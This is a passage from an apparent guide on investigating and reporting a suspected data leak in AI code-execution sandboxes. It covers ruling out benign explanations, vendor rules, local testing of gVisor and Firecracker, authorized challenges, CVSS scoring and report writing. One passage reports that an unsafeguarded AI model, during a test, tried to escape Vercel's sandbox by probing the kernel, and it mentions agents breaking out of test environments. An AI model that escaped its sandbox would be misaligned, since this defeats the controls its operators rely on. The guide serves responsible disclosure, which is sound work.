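In some directories, Linux presents information about running programs and devices as if it were stored files, and gVisor generates its own version of this information. Strange names there may be part of gVisor's imitation of an ordinary Linux system. The sandbox's list of file systems usually shows whether a directory is one of these, and reading that list is harmless. The researcher can also install gVisor at home and see whether the same names appear.

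A researcher can easily leave files behind in a session without noticing. The tool may unpack an uploaded file or save a preview, and the model may create working files without any mention in the chat. To rule out these leftovers, the researcher can open a new session, upload nothing and list the directory before doing anything else.

However, a new session isn't always clean. The LessWrong post reported that OpenAI's tool had kept some state between sessions. A commenter hoped that this applied only to sessions of the same user, but couldn't tell. Using a second account to which the researcher has never uploaded anything partly solves this problem, because files from the first account shouldn't appear there.

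The second account also allows a more direct test. On the first account, the researcher saves a harmless file with a long random name in their own working folder, rather than in the strange directory, which may belong to somebody else. They then look for that name in the directory's listing on the second account. If it appears, files are passing between accounts, and the researcher has shown this without touching anyone else's data. If it doesn't, the test shows little, because the two sessions may have run on different machines.

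The last ordinary explanation is that the vendor intended the behaviour and has documented it. The researcher can search the product's documentation, release notes and bounty rules. A match usually settles the question, but the behaviour may still be intended if the search finds nothing, because vendors can be slow to describe their products. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) wrote that ChatGPT's code tool had received a "massive upgrade" in the preceding months and that he couldn't find documentation of the new features anywhere.

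Some of those features could easily be mistaken for a leak. In a companion note, *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, Willison (2026) reported that the sandbox blocked ordinary internet requests from the user's code, but package managers could fetch software through OpenAI's internal servers, and a separate download tool could fetch files from some public addresses. A researcher who knew only that the code had no internet access might see an internal server's address, or a file that had plainly come from the web, and report a failed boundary, even though both would be normal in that environment.

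For the directory, these checks could show that the script ran and that neither the session nor the researcher's accounts produced the files. They can't show whether the vendor or another customer put the files there. The lead therefore reaches the third level of evidence and most of the fourth, and the vendor has to establish the rest.

### OpenAI's request for system output

OpenAI requires a report of a claimed escape to include the output of `uname -a`, a standard Linux command that prints the name and version of the system it runs on. OpenAI's sample of the normal output is a single line with kernel version 4.4.0 and a 2016 date.

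This works well when someone has mistaken the sandbox for the machine it runs on, because OpenAI's staff can close the report without reproducing anything.

The line is useful because it is odd. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *Reverse Engineering OpenAI Code Execution to make it run C and JavaScript*, explains that the 2016 version comes from gVisor, not the real kernel. A program that had escaped to the host would normally see the host kernel's version and date, which would be different. A match is therefore good evidence that the program was still inside gVisor. But it doesn't show whose sandbox the program was in, because code that had reached another customer's sandbox would probably see the same version and date.

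An unusual result is weaker evidence of an escape than it looks. OpenAI may have replaced or updated the sandbox without updating the sample, a real possibility given the upgrade Willison noticed. A model may also invent the line, and any program can print any text. Before treating a different kernel version as a sign of escape, a researcher should run the command in an ordinary new session on the same day. If that session gives the same version, the sample is probably just out of date.

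Many leads produce no unusual output. For the directory in the example, the command would print the normal line no matter who owned the files. It would also print the normal line in a sandbox that can reach a forbidden network address, because the program making the connection never leaves the sandbox.

Strictly, the requirement doesn't apply to such leads, since OpenAI addresses it to people who think they have run code "outside the sandbox". A researcher should still include the normal output, because it may help the staff find the session. OpenAI's sample shows a long string of letters and digits where Linux prints the machine's name. If each sandbox gets its own string, an engineer could use it to look up the right records.

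Willison quoted the requirement in November 2024, and it was still in OpenAI's rules a year later. In June 2026 OpenAI still referred researchers to its bug bounty page for the detailed rules. The requirement probably still stands, but a researcher should check that page before sending a report.

### Testing a local copy

A researcher who wants to know how a leak could happen can often install the same open-source sandbox software, such as gVisor or Firecracker, on their own machine. They can then run tests that would be forbidden on the vendor's servers and report the exact results to the vendor.

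A local copy of gVisor would show only whether the directory's file names come from gVisor itself. If a plain installation has the same names, they do, and this lead is closed. If it doesn't, the names come from something the vendor added, such as its own image or storage system, and the researcher has no copy of either.

Even when the suspected flaw is in the open-source part, the vendor may run a different version from the one the researcher tests. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative security study, found that when researchers and developers coordinated a disclosure, the developers of the underlying software had a fix ready on the day the flaw became public. Products built on that software took anywhere from no time to more than 471 days to adopt the fix, and for some the study could not determine the delay. A researcher who tests the newest version may therefore miss a flaw that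 is still in the vendor's version, and one who tests an old version may find a flaw that the vendor has already fixed.

The vendor's configuration can matter as much as the software version. Copy Fail is a publicly known Linux flaw that can let code in one container affect other customers on the same machine. *Not affected by Copy Fail, here's why*, from the sandbox company E2B, explains why the company thinks the flaw can't do this in its product. Each E2B sandbox has its own kernel, and the company says it builds those kernels without the faulty module. A researcher could reproduce Copy Fail on an ordinary Linux machine and still be wrong to say that E2B's customers were exposed. E2B has an interest in saying its product is safe, but a researcher who disagreed would need evidence from E2B's configuration, not their own.

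A local result is most useful in a report as a possible explanation of what is happening. The researcher should give the exact version and settings they used, so the vendor's engineers can see where their system differs.

### Targets that vendors open to attack

Vendors sometimes give researchers permission to attack a system, which lets them go further than they could on an ordinary hosted product. Google's *kCTF VRP Setup* invites researchers to demonstrate exploits against a cluster that the company runs for this purpose. Since June 2023, Google has directed reports of Linux kernel flaws to a separate program.

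Hacking contests offer another legal setting. In May 2026, Pwn2Own Berlin included the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex for the first time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026), an attack on an agent had to begin with something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or code repository, and involve a common use of the agent. Vendors then had 90 days to release a fix before the organizers published the flaw.

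A bounty offer doesn't necessarily give a researcher permission to test, however. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $2,500 for getting a model to escape its sandbox and lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. But 0DIN is a separate bounty program with a Mozilla contact address, and the page contains no authorization from those companies. A researcher testing one of the listed products still needs permission from the company that runs it.

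The clearest recent example of an authorized target is the hosted sandbox that Vercel, a cloud company, sells for code written by AI agents. Vercel (2026) opened it to researchers from August 18 to September 1, 2026, and offered up to $1 million in total. Low-severity reports could earn $1,000 to $5,000, and critical ones $25,000 to $50,000. The top reward was for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data.

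According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* (2026), Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, presented the challenge as a response to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. Vercel's chief technology officer had already had an AI model without safeguards try to escape the sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it examined the kernel it could see and built a virtual machine to reproduce its ideas in, much as a human researcher would use a local copy.

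Vercel told researchers where its isolation boundary was. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with a Linux container inside it, where the customer's code runs. Vercel treats the microVM as the boundary and the container as a convenience for developers, so escaping only the container earned nothing. Researchers had to reach the host or another customer's sandbox, crash another customer's sandbox, or defeat the firewall that limits network connections. Without this explanation, a researcher who got out of the container might reasonably have reported a sandbox escape.

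Vercel also required a live proof of concept and refused to pay for findings based only on reading code. "We need to see the boundary break", it wrote. This is a fair demand when the vendor has authorized researchers to break the boundary, but it would be a poor rule for an ordinary hosted product. The researcher in the example would have earned nothing in Vercel's challenge for the directory alone, but could have gone on to test the boundary, which most vendors don't clearly allow. The permission applied only to Vercel's sandbox and lasted two weeks.

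### What the Vercel challenge found

Yibelo (2026) writes in *PwnEscape* that the challenge produced one critical finding, a Linux kernel flaw that he and his colleagues at the security company pwn.ai discovered within three days. The flaw was not specific to Vercel, and it let code in a virtual machine obtain small pieces of the host's memory. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports that Vercel paid Yibelo the maximum of $50,000.

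Blanco (2026) explains in *PwnEscape* that Yibelo later achieved a complete escape, but only in his own laboratory, where he crashed host machines and ran code on them as root. Vercel confirmed the memory leak on its production systems, but said it had no reports of anyone accessing customers' files, secrets or application data. Blanco warns that mixing the laboratory and production evidence exaggerates the incident.

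The laboratory setup also differed from a normal installation. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* (2026) points out that Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a protective layer that limits what an attacker can do after taking control of Firecracker. Operators aren't supposed to run it this way in production. The same kernel flaw led to a full escape in the laboratory and a confirmed memory leak at Vercel, while AWS, which created Firecracker, said the flaw didn't affect three of its main computing services. The laboratory result still showed that the flaw could do much more than leak memory, which gave other operators a good reason to check their own systems.

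By completing the escape at home, Yibelo also avoided running code on a machine that served Vercel's customers. According to iTnews, pwn.ai used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reasoning and put its model costs at under $700, excluding the researchers' time. A researcher with a good lead about an open-source component may therefore be able to investigate it at home for a modest sum, if they can judge the model's output.

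The public description of the flaw's cause changed even after Vercel had confirmed the finding. Rauch first announced "a KVM zero day", meaning a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The flaw turned out to be in the host's networking code. Yibelo still calls it a KVM escape, but explains that the name describes the boundary he crossed, not the code that contained the bug. An engineer who took the first description literally might have searched the wrong part of the kernel.

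The researcher with the directory knows far less than Rauch did. They can confidently describe the directory, the three sessions and the two accounts, but should present any theory about shared storage or a faulty image as a guess.

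## How should severity be rated when the impact is unknown?

Vendors often ask a researcher how serious a flaw is. The researcher who found the directory can't give a single answer, because nothing is wrong if the files came with the standard image, but the vendor may have a serious breach if they belong to other customers. The researcher can still give a useful rating for each case by stating the facts it depends on.

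### Severity and confidence

Severity is how bad a flaw would be if the report were true, and confidence is how likely the report is to be true. The two can vary independently, so a researcher may have only weak evidence of a disastrous flaw.

People often merge severity and confidence into one rating by calling an alarming but uncertain report "medium". This misleads the engineer who reads it, because a confirmed medium flaw can wait for the next round of fixes. If the report is about an unexpected directory, for example, someone needs to find out soon whose files it holds. That person will then have either an emergency or nothing to fix.

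Severity is also different from risk. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, warns in its *User Guide* (2019) that CVSS measures severity and is not enough to assess risk, which also depends on factors such as how exposed a system is and who threatens it. An attacker's interest in the directory therefore affects the risk, but doesn't change whose files are in it.

### Demonstrated severity, conditional severity and the ceiling

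Demonstrated severity is the rating that the verified facts alone support. The researcher has verified that a script lists the same unfamiliar directory in three sessions on two accounts. This doesn't show harm to anyone, so the rating in the report should be "no impact demonstrated". A score of zero would be misleading because an engineer could read it as a claim that the directory is harmless.

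A conditional severity rating applies only if a named open question turns out to have a stated answer. Here, it is not known whether the directory holds other customers' files or, if it does, whether code in the sandbox can read them. The second question matters because Linux can let a program list the files in a directory without letting it open them.

The severity ceiling is the highest conditional severity that the observations allow without assuming another, unobserved flaw. Some people use "ceiling" to mean the most a reporter may claim today, which is closer to demonstrated severity. An engineer who understands the word that way could mistake a high ceiling for a proven result. In a report, "the highest rating if both answers are yes" is safer wording.

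FIRST has no term for a conditional rating, but it accepts something similar for software libraries. Because an analyst scoring a flaw in a library can't know how every program will use it, FIRST tells the analyst to score the reasonable worst case and explain the assumption. A product that contains the library but never calls the faulty function then gets its own score of 0. If a flaw's severity differs between product versions or platforms, FIRST also lets analysts publish several scores, provided they explain which score applies where.

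Both rules assume that the flaw exists, so they are only a partial precedent. FIRST also tells analysts to limit impacts to an outcome "which they are confident an attacker is able to achieve", and the researcher isn't confident that an attacker can read anyone's files. A conditional rating therefore gives the score the flaw would have if the condition were true, and the vendor has to confirm the condition before anyone publishes that rating as the flaw's CVSS score.

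### The CVSS 3.1 formula

A CVSS 3.1 base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much harm follows. The directory example uses the same four exploitability values throughout:

- Attack Vector is Network (AV:N), because an attacker reaches the hosted tool over the internet.
- Attack Complexity is Low (AC:L), because the listing worked in every session.
- Privileges Required is Low (PR:L), because an attacker needs only an ordinary account.
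- User Interaction is None (UI:N), because no other person has to do anything.

The harm has three parts. Confidentiality (C) covers the disclosure of information, Integrity (I) covers unauthorized changes to it, and Availability (A) covers disruption of the service. Each can be None, Low or High. FIRST assigns every value a number and combines the numbers as follows, where ISS stands for the impact sub-score:

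```
ISS = 1 − [(1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Scope is Unchanged:
  Impact = 6.42 × ISS
  Base score = Roundup(Minimum(Impact + Exploitability, 10))

If Scope is Changed:
  Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
  Base score = Roundup(Minimum(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))

If Impact is 0 or less, the base score is 0.
```

Roundup rounds a number up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the same formula.

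The Scope metric (S) records whether a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority, which is FIRST's term for a mechanism that controls access, such as an operating system or a sandbox. If a program in a virtual machine can read files on the host, Scope is Changed (S:C), because different authorities govern the virtual machine and the host. If the harm stays under the same authority, Scope is Unchanged (S:U). The metric is unrelated to program scope, the list of products and flaw types that a vendor accepts.

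### Scoring the directory

With a changed scope, the four exploitability values become 0.85, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.85. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.1096.

If the directory is part of the standard image, the listing reveals only what the vendor gives every customer. FIRST counts only an increase in access or some other bad outcome as impact. All three impact values are therefore None, ISS is 0, and the score is 0.0 no matter how easy the listing was to obtain.

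If the listing exposes other customers' file names, Confidentiality is Low, which has the value 0.22. FIRST uses Low when the attacker can't choose what information they get, or when the loss is limited, and when no direct, serious harm follows. ISS is then 0.22, and the calculation runs:

```
Impact = 7.52 × (0.22 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.22 − 0.02)^15 = 1.4363
1.08 × (1.4363 + 3.1096) = 4.9096, which rounds up to 5.0
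```

If code in the sandbox can also read the files, Confidentiality is High, with the value 0.56:

```
Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 = 3.9928
1.08 × (3.9928 + 3.1096) = 7.6706, which rounds up to 7.7
```

| What the vendor finds | Scope and impact | Base score | FIRST's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files belong to the standard image. | No impact | 0.0 | None |
| The listing exposes other customers' file names. | S:C/C:L/I:N/A:N | 5.0 | Medium |
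| Code in the sandbox can also read the contents. | S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N | 7.7 | High |

The maximum severity score is 7.7, which applies if the contents are sensitive or the attacker can read everything in the storage area. A few worthless files would justify only a Low rating. A file name that revealed a secret merger might justify High, even if nobody opened the file.

Raters could also disagree about Scope. A vendor might deliberately connect one storage area to all sandboxes and rely on file permissions to keep customers apart. If those permissions fail, a rater could choose Scope Unchanged, citing FIRST's guidance that Scope doesn't change where a valid path across the boundary already exists. That choice lowers the scores from 5.0 to 4.3 and from 7.7 (High) to 6.5 (Medium). A rater who thinks the attack starts inside the sandbox might instead choose Local for Attack Vector, which also lowers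 7.7 to 6.5.

Professional raters disagree about such choices even when the flaw is public. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 02/20/2025* (2025) compares NIST's ratings with those of VulDB, a vulnerability database. For one flaw, CVE-2024-2684, VulDB rated Scope as Unchanged, while NIST rated it as Changed because its analyst had identified a crossed security boundary. They also disagreed about Privileges Required and Confidentiality. A researcher should therefore give the full string of values with every score, as FIRST requires of anyone who publishes one. The vendor can then change a single value without guessing the others.

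### Why the ceiling is not 9.9

The researcher has seen only a directory listing, which is not enough to rate the impact as a complete compromise. Reading the files would use the same apparent access again, but changing them would require write access, and the researcher has observed no sign of that. Rating all three impacts High (S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H) would give an ISS of 0.9148, an Impact of 6.0477 and a total of 9.89, which rounds up to 9.9 (Critical).

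New evidence could raise the maximum severity rating. The sandbox's list of file systems usually shows whether Linux mounted a storage area as read-only or writable. If it is read-only, the Integrity value of None is well supported. If it is writable and the listing the researcher already has shows that the sandbox's user has permission to change the files, the researcher should ask the vendor about write access rather than test it, because a test could damage somebody's work.

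Even write access would not justify a score of 9.9. FIRST explains that Availability refers to the operation of a service, so an attacker who deletes files from a web server that keeps running has harmed only Integrity. With High for Confidentiality and Integrity but None for Availability, the directory would score 9.6. A score of 9.9 would also require evidence that an attacker could disrupt or slow the service, because even a Low value for Availability raises the score to 9.9.

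FIRST's guide illustrates the limit with a web server that reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends a simple request. The analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can use the password anywhere. "Impact should stop there", the guide advises, so the flaw scores 7.5 for the loss of confidentiality alone. In a second example, a user who is already logged in obtains the same password. That user can log in again as the administrator, so all three impacts are High and the score is 7.8.

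The ceiling also stays at 7.7 if a file in the directory is named like a secret key. The key might open the vendor's other systems, but the researcher hasn't seen the key or anywhere to use it. The report should still mention the name, because a vendor that recognizes it may want to replace the key at once.

Attackers chain flaws together, and FIRST allows analysts to score the chain. In its example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects if a user cooperates. Another gives full control of the machine to someone who can already run code on it. By FIRST's formula, they score 6.3 and 7.8 separately and 8.8 together. But FIRST makes the analyst responsible for identifying the vulnerabilities in the chain and tells them to list each one with its own score. A researcher who hasn't confirmed even one flaw can describe a possible chain but shouldn't score it.

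### Report Confidence in version 3.1

CVSS 3.1 has an optional metric for doubt about a flaw. FIRST calls it Report Confidence and defines it as the degree of confidence that a vulnerability exists and that the known technical details are credible. The base score is multiplied by one of these values:

| Report Confidence | Typical evidence | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The vendor has confirmed the flaw, or others can reproduce it. | 1.00 |
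| Reasonable | The cause is uncertain, but the bug seems reproducible and at least one impact is verifiable. | 0.96 |
| Unknown | There are signs of a vulnerability, but its true nature is uncertain. | 0.92 |

If an analyst leaves the metric out, the formula uses 1.00, the same value as for a confirmed flaw. An unsure researcher's 7.7 then looks the same as a 7.7 that the vendor has verified.

The directory fits Unknown best. The listing is reproducible, but Reasonable also requires a verifiable impact, and the researcher has none. The score becomes 7.7 × 0.92 = 7.084, which rounds up to 7.1 and is still rated High. This drop of 0.6 is only slightly larger than the deviation of 0.5 that FIRST accepted between its formula and the severity levels its experts intended.

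The reduction is too small for the multiplier to be a probability. If it were, Unknown would mean that the report was 92% likely to be true, which is far too high for a lead whose nature nobody understands. FIRST also meant the metric to reflect how much technical knowledge would-be attackers have. That makes sense for a published flaw, but attackers' knowledge has little to do with whether the files belong to other customers.

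Multiplying by a real probability would not work either. Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher gives the standard image an 80% chance, exposed file names alone 10%, and readable contents 10%. The average score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 7.7 = 1.27. That is Low on FIRST's scale, although none of the three outcomes is a low-severity flaw. An engineer who saw only the average might leave the report for months, even though the researcher sees a one-in-five chance that customers' information is exposed.

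Keeping the probabilities separate avoids this mistake and shows that the ceiling can't be more likely than the conditions it depends on. Code can read other customers' files in the directory only if the directory contains some, so a researcher who is unsure whose files they are must be at least as unsure about the 7.7 rating. Most researchers can't justify exact percentages, but they can describe their doubt in a sentence: "The directory may well be part of the standard image, but I could not match it to any installed package."

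### What changed in version 4.0

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 on November 1, 2023. This version retired the Report Confidence and Scope metrics, according to FIRST's summary of the changes, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*.

Sources outside FIRST disagree about why CVSS 4.0 removed Report Confidence. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says the aim was to lower final scores because many base scores were too high. This is hard to follow, since Report Confidence could only lower a score or leave it unchanged. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a comment on the 4.0 preview by the security company Finite State, says the metric was removed because people almost always chose the same value for it. That seems more plausible, though it isn't FIRST's own explanation.

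CVSS 4.0 still has an exploit maturity metric, which can lower a score if nobody has published attack code or used the flaw. This metric measures what attackers can do with a flaw, so it doesn't replace Report Confidence. Researchers who use 4.0 have to state their doubts in the text.

Version 4.0 replaces Scope with two sets of impact values. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for 4.0, separates the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, from subsequent systems, which suffer harm because of it. Confidentiality, for example, becomes VC for the vulnerable system and SC for subsequent systems. An analyst using 4.0 records both impacts, whereas an analyst using 3.1 who marks Scope as Changed records only the worse one.

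If the flaw is in the sandbox and the files are in a separate storage system, VC is None because the flaw exposes nothing in the sandbox that the user isn't allowed to see. SC is Low if the listing exposes only customers' file names and High if the contents are readable. If the storage is part of the sandbox service, the same loss counts under VC instead. The researcher can't see how the vendor has divided its systems, so the vendor should make the final choice between VC and SC.

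The 3.1 scores don't carry over to 4.0, which uses a different scoring method and changes some definitions. For example, an account that anyone can create generally doesn't count as a required privilege if the attacker can grant themselves privileges during the attack. A researcher whose vendor wants a 4.0 score should enter the values for each condition in FIRST's calculator and state the version, because the same number can mean something different in 3.1.

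### SSVC and Bugcrowd's categories

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for choosing an action without calculating a score. An analyst works through a decision tree, answering a series of questions to reach a recommendation. The questions depend on who is deciding.

CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* explains that, in the version for coordinators, the analyst's judgment of whether a report is credible is one of seven inputs. The others include how many suppliers are involved, how useful the flaw would be to an attacker, and whether it threatens public safety. The possible decisions are to decline the report, track it without taking action, or coordinate a response.

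CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* tells the analyst to start by presuming that a report is credible, because some extra work on a bad report is better than rejecting a good one. Confirmation by the vendor or an independent analyst establishes credibility. Without confirmation, the analyst weighs the signs for and against, though CERT/CC says they can't be added up on a scale. Steps to reproduce the problem and a clear attack scenario count in favor, while raw tool output and vague claims about impact count against.

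The analyst judges the reporter's claims about impact separately from whether the vulnerability exists, so a report can be credible even if its severity rating is wrong. The researcher can therefore document the directory listing thoroughly without deciding how important it is.

Weak evidence can justify action when the possible harm is large enough. CERT/CC normally declines reports that aren't credible, but its decision table allows it to coordinate a response to one that is already public if the flaw affects several suppliers, would be extremely useful to attackers and has a significant impact on public safety.

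Some versions of SSVC leave out credibility. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists five inputs, such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw and how widely essential services depend on the affected product. None of them covers doubt about whether the flaw exists, so this version is more useful once the vendor has confirmed the directory's contents.

Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bounty, publishes a Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy that lists types of flaws and gives each a usual priority, from P1 (most urgent) to P5 (informational). OpenAI uses the taxonomy for its initial rating of most findings, but may change the priority based on likelihood or impact at its sole discretion. It promises a detailed explanation if it lowers the rating.

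Fixed categories are quick to use and help staff rate similar flaws consistently. They work less well for an unconfirmed lead, because the researcher must choose a flaw type before anyone knows whether there is a flaw. If the form requires a choice, the type that matches the suspected leak is better than "informational" because the report is more likely to reach someone who can check the directory. The first line of the report should say that the leak is unconfirmed.

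### Does a high number mislead triage?

A reasonable objection to mentioning 7.7 at all is that people who see a number tend to keep their own estimates close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An engineer who reads "up to 7.7" may start from High and look for reasons to lower the rating, even though the evidence does not yet demonstrate any impact. Somebody may also copy the number into a tracking system without the qualification. No published study seems to measure anchoring in vulnerability triage, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

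A score can also have unintended consequences. FIRST notes that under payment-card security rules, merchants had to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Both conditional scores for the directory are above 4.0. A company that automatically applied a similar rule could start emergency work over files that came with its own image.

A high severity score can also make an engineer trust the report less. CERT/CC counts exaggerated impact against a report's credibility and recommends more skepticism as the claims become more extreme. It is also wary of reports that claim dire impact for a vulnerability that was trivial to find. A report about the directory could easily look like one of these, because the researcher found the directory by listing some folders and suggests that the vendor may be exposing its customers' files.

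But if a report leaves out how severe the problem could be and says only "unfamiliar directory, no impact demonstrated", the vendor may take it for a curiosity and not look at it for weeks. If the files do belong to other customers, they remain exposed all that time. CERT/CC also counts vagueness about impact against a report, and considers it a sign of credibility when a report neither exaggerates nor understates its impact.

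A vendor should check now if the probability of a leak, multiplied by the harm that delay would cause, is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to identify the directory, and delay would do harm equivalent to 1,000 hours of work if the leak were real. The check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above one in a thousand. These figures are invented, but an engineer with access to the image and the storage system may well need less than an hour.

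The same calculation shows why the ceiling isn't enough by itself. Anyone can claim that a worthless observation might have frightening consequences, and a vendor that checked every such report would have little time for anything else. The researcher has to show that the probability isn't negligible, and the repeated sessions, the second account and the excluded explanations are better evidence of that than any score.

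On balance, the researcher should include the worst-case score, but state the condition before the number. The researcher could write: "I have not demonstrated any impact. If these are other customers' files, I would rate the exposure of the file names 5.0 under CVSS 3.1. If code in the sandbox can also read the contents, I would rate it 7.7." An engineer who reads this learns which two facts to check, and can discard both scores if the files turn out to belong to the standard image. The report's title should describe the directory and omit the scores, because people often see a title without the text below it.

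Some forms accept only one number, and no single score accurately represents an unknown impact. A score of 0.0 could cause an automatic filter to discard the report before anyone reads it, while 7.7 suggests a confirmed impact. The researcher should leave the field blank if the form allows it. Otherwise, 7.7 is the better choice if the description begins with "No impact demonstrated", because an engineer who opens the report can correct a high score in a minute.

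## What should the report say?

The person who opens the report knows nothing about the three sessions, the two accounts or the directory, so it should include what the researcher saw, how to reproduce it and what to look up. CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* warns that reports may be delayed or rejected if they leave out too much. HackerOne's *Quality Reports* advises researchers to be comprehensive yet concise. A report about the directory needs about 500 words.

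### What reporting forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents in AI products and checked each form for almost 30 kinds of information. The table shows six of the forms. Some have a range because some fields appear only after certain answers.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
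| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |

The researchers looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

MITRE ATLAS's form for reporting attacks on AI systems has more than seven times as many fields as OpenAI's form but covers less than twice as many kinds of information. A short form is therefore no reason to leave information out, because anything without its own field can go in an open text field.

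Most of the forms ask for the model's name but not its version, how the user accessed it or where the user was. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need all of these details to fix a flaw. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, such as Cursor. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, although the organizations that receive reports called this information critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

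None of the survey's categories of information covers verification limits, which state what the researcher tested, what they didn't test, and why. If a form has no field for these limits, they belong in the description, directly after the verified facts. An engineer who reads that the researcher saw a directory will want to know whether the researcher opened anything in it. The most important limit should also be in the summary, because staff may forward the summary without the rest. An attachment is the worst place for the limits, since many readers will never open it.

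FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, has up to 30 fields, 6 of them required. A researcher can fill it in and download the result without sending it to anyone, so it can serve as a checklist. It has an "unknown" option for the affected system so that people who don't know the answer don't have to select a wrong one. On forms that lack this option, the researcher should write "unknown" in a text field rather than guess.

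### Title and summary

Staff use the title to decide who should read the report. A good title describes what the researcher saw and includes the detail that makes it interesting, such as "Code sandbox lists the same unexplained directory on two accounts". "Sandbox escape exposes customer data" contains two claims that the researcher can't support. An engineer would probably look for code running outside the sandbox, find none and close the report. "Possible sandbox escape" has much the same problem, because the engineer would still look for an escape that nobody has seen. "Strange files" is accurate but gives nobody a reason to open the report.

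The summary should be one paragraph that makes sense by itself. In four sentences, the researcher should say what the script listed, give the two main explanations, state that they opened no files and ask the vendor to find out who wrote the files. An engineer with access to the storage system could act on this without reading further. A summary such as "I discovered a critical isolation failure that could allow attackers to steal the confidential data of all users" doesn't tell the reader what happened, and its only concrete word, "all", is a guess.

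Anthropic accepts only one vulnerability per report unless the researcher needs to chain several to show impact. If the researcher also noticed an odd network address in the sandbox, that observation should go in a separate report. Otherwise the vendor might explain the address and close the report without addressing the directory.

### Environment, times and steps

CERT/CC asks for the exact product version, which a customer of a hosted tool usually can't see. The vendor may also have replaced the sandbox by the time somebody reads the report. A precise time solves both problems, because the vendor can look up what it was running then. "Tested on the latest version last week" is too vague to be much help. The researcher should give the time of each session in UTC, the session identifier if the product shows one, the model name, the type of account and whether they used the website or the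 API.

FLARE-AI has an optional field for session identifiers so that developers can find the right logs. Several developers wanted something more reliable than a text box, such as an automatically generated link to the session. Anthropic requires researchers to create their test accounts with a HackerOne e-mail alias and add their HackerOne name to each request, which helps its staff find the traffic.

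The report should give steps that reproduce the observation and go no further. "Ask the assistant to explore its file system" is a poor instruction, because the model may run a different command each time. The researcher should instead attach the script and explain what it prints. They should also say how often it worked, so an engineer who sees nothing on the first attempt knows whether to try again.

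The Microsoft Security Response Center's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* accepts a proof of concept as text or code if it includes every step and any special settings. The best proofs of concept contain no unnecessary instructions and work reliably within a reasonable time. A short script that lists one directory fits this description, even though it proves much less than the exploits Microsoft had in mind.

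Microsoft's sample report ends with an expected result and an observed result, and the researcher can copy this layout. The researcher doesn't know what the vendor intended, so the expected result should come from something they can cite: "Expected: only files that I created or that the documentation mentions. Observed: 38 other file names." If the documentation mentions the directory, the researcher will find that out while writing this and can drop the report.

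### Facts, inferences and verification limits

A verified fact is one the researcher can match to a saved output or a note made at the time. "The listing contained the same 38 names in all three sessions" qualifies, but "The sandbox exposes other users' files" does not. The researcher should include the fact about the listing even though it is evidence against a leak, since files in a standard image would also stay the same across sessions. An engineer who discovers that the researcher left out an unfavourable fact will have reason to doubt the rest of the report.

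The report should put inferences in a separate part, because a hurried reader can mistake a confident explanation for an observation. The researcher could write "One explanation is that every sandbox shares a storage area, but I can't see how your storage works" instead of "The storage system is misconfigured."

Vendors sometimes give researchers a financial reason to sound more certain. In the bounty for its desktop applications and on-premises servers, Microsoft listed $8,000 for a high-quality report of a critical information leak and $3,000 for a low-quality one. But to reach the highest quality level, a report needed a detailed, correct analysis that included the root cause as far as possible. Academic researchers who advised on FLARE-AI also questioned whether outsiders can know the cause of a flaw in a closed system.

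Microsoft encourages people to submit reports even when those reports won't be of the highest quality. In October, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would instead assess reports submitted from October 20, 2026 as Complete or Not Complete, so a researcher should read the current requirements before deciding how much analysis to include.

The researcher should give a reason for each verification limit: "I did not open any file, because the files may belong to other customers. I did not test a paid account, because I don't have one." The common sentence "Further testing was not possible" is unhelpful because it could mean that the researcher was forbidden to continue, lacked the means or ran out of time, and the vendor should respond differently to each. If the rules were the obstacle, the vendor can give permission or do the test itself. If the researcher had no paid account, the vendor might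 lend them one.

### Severity and open scope questions

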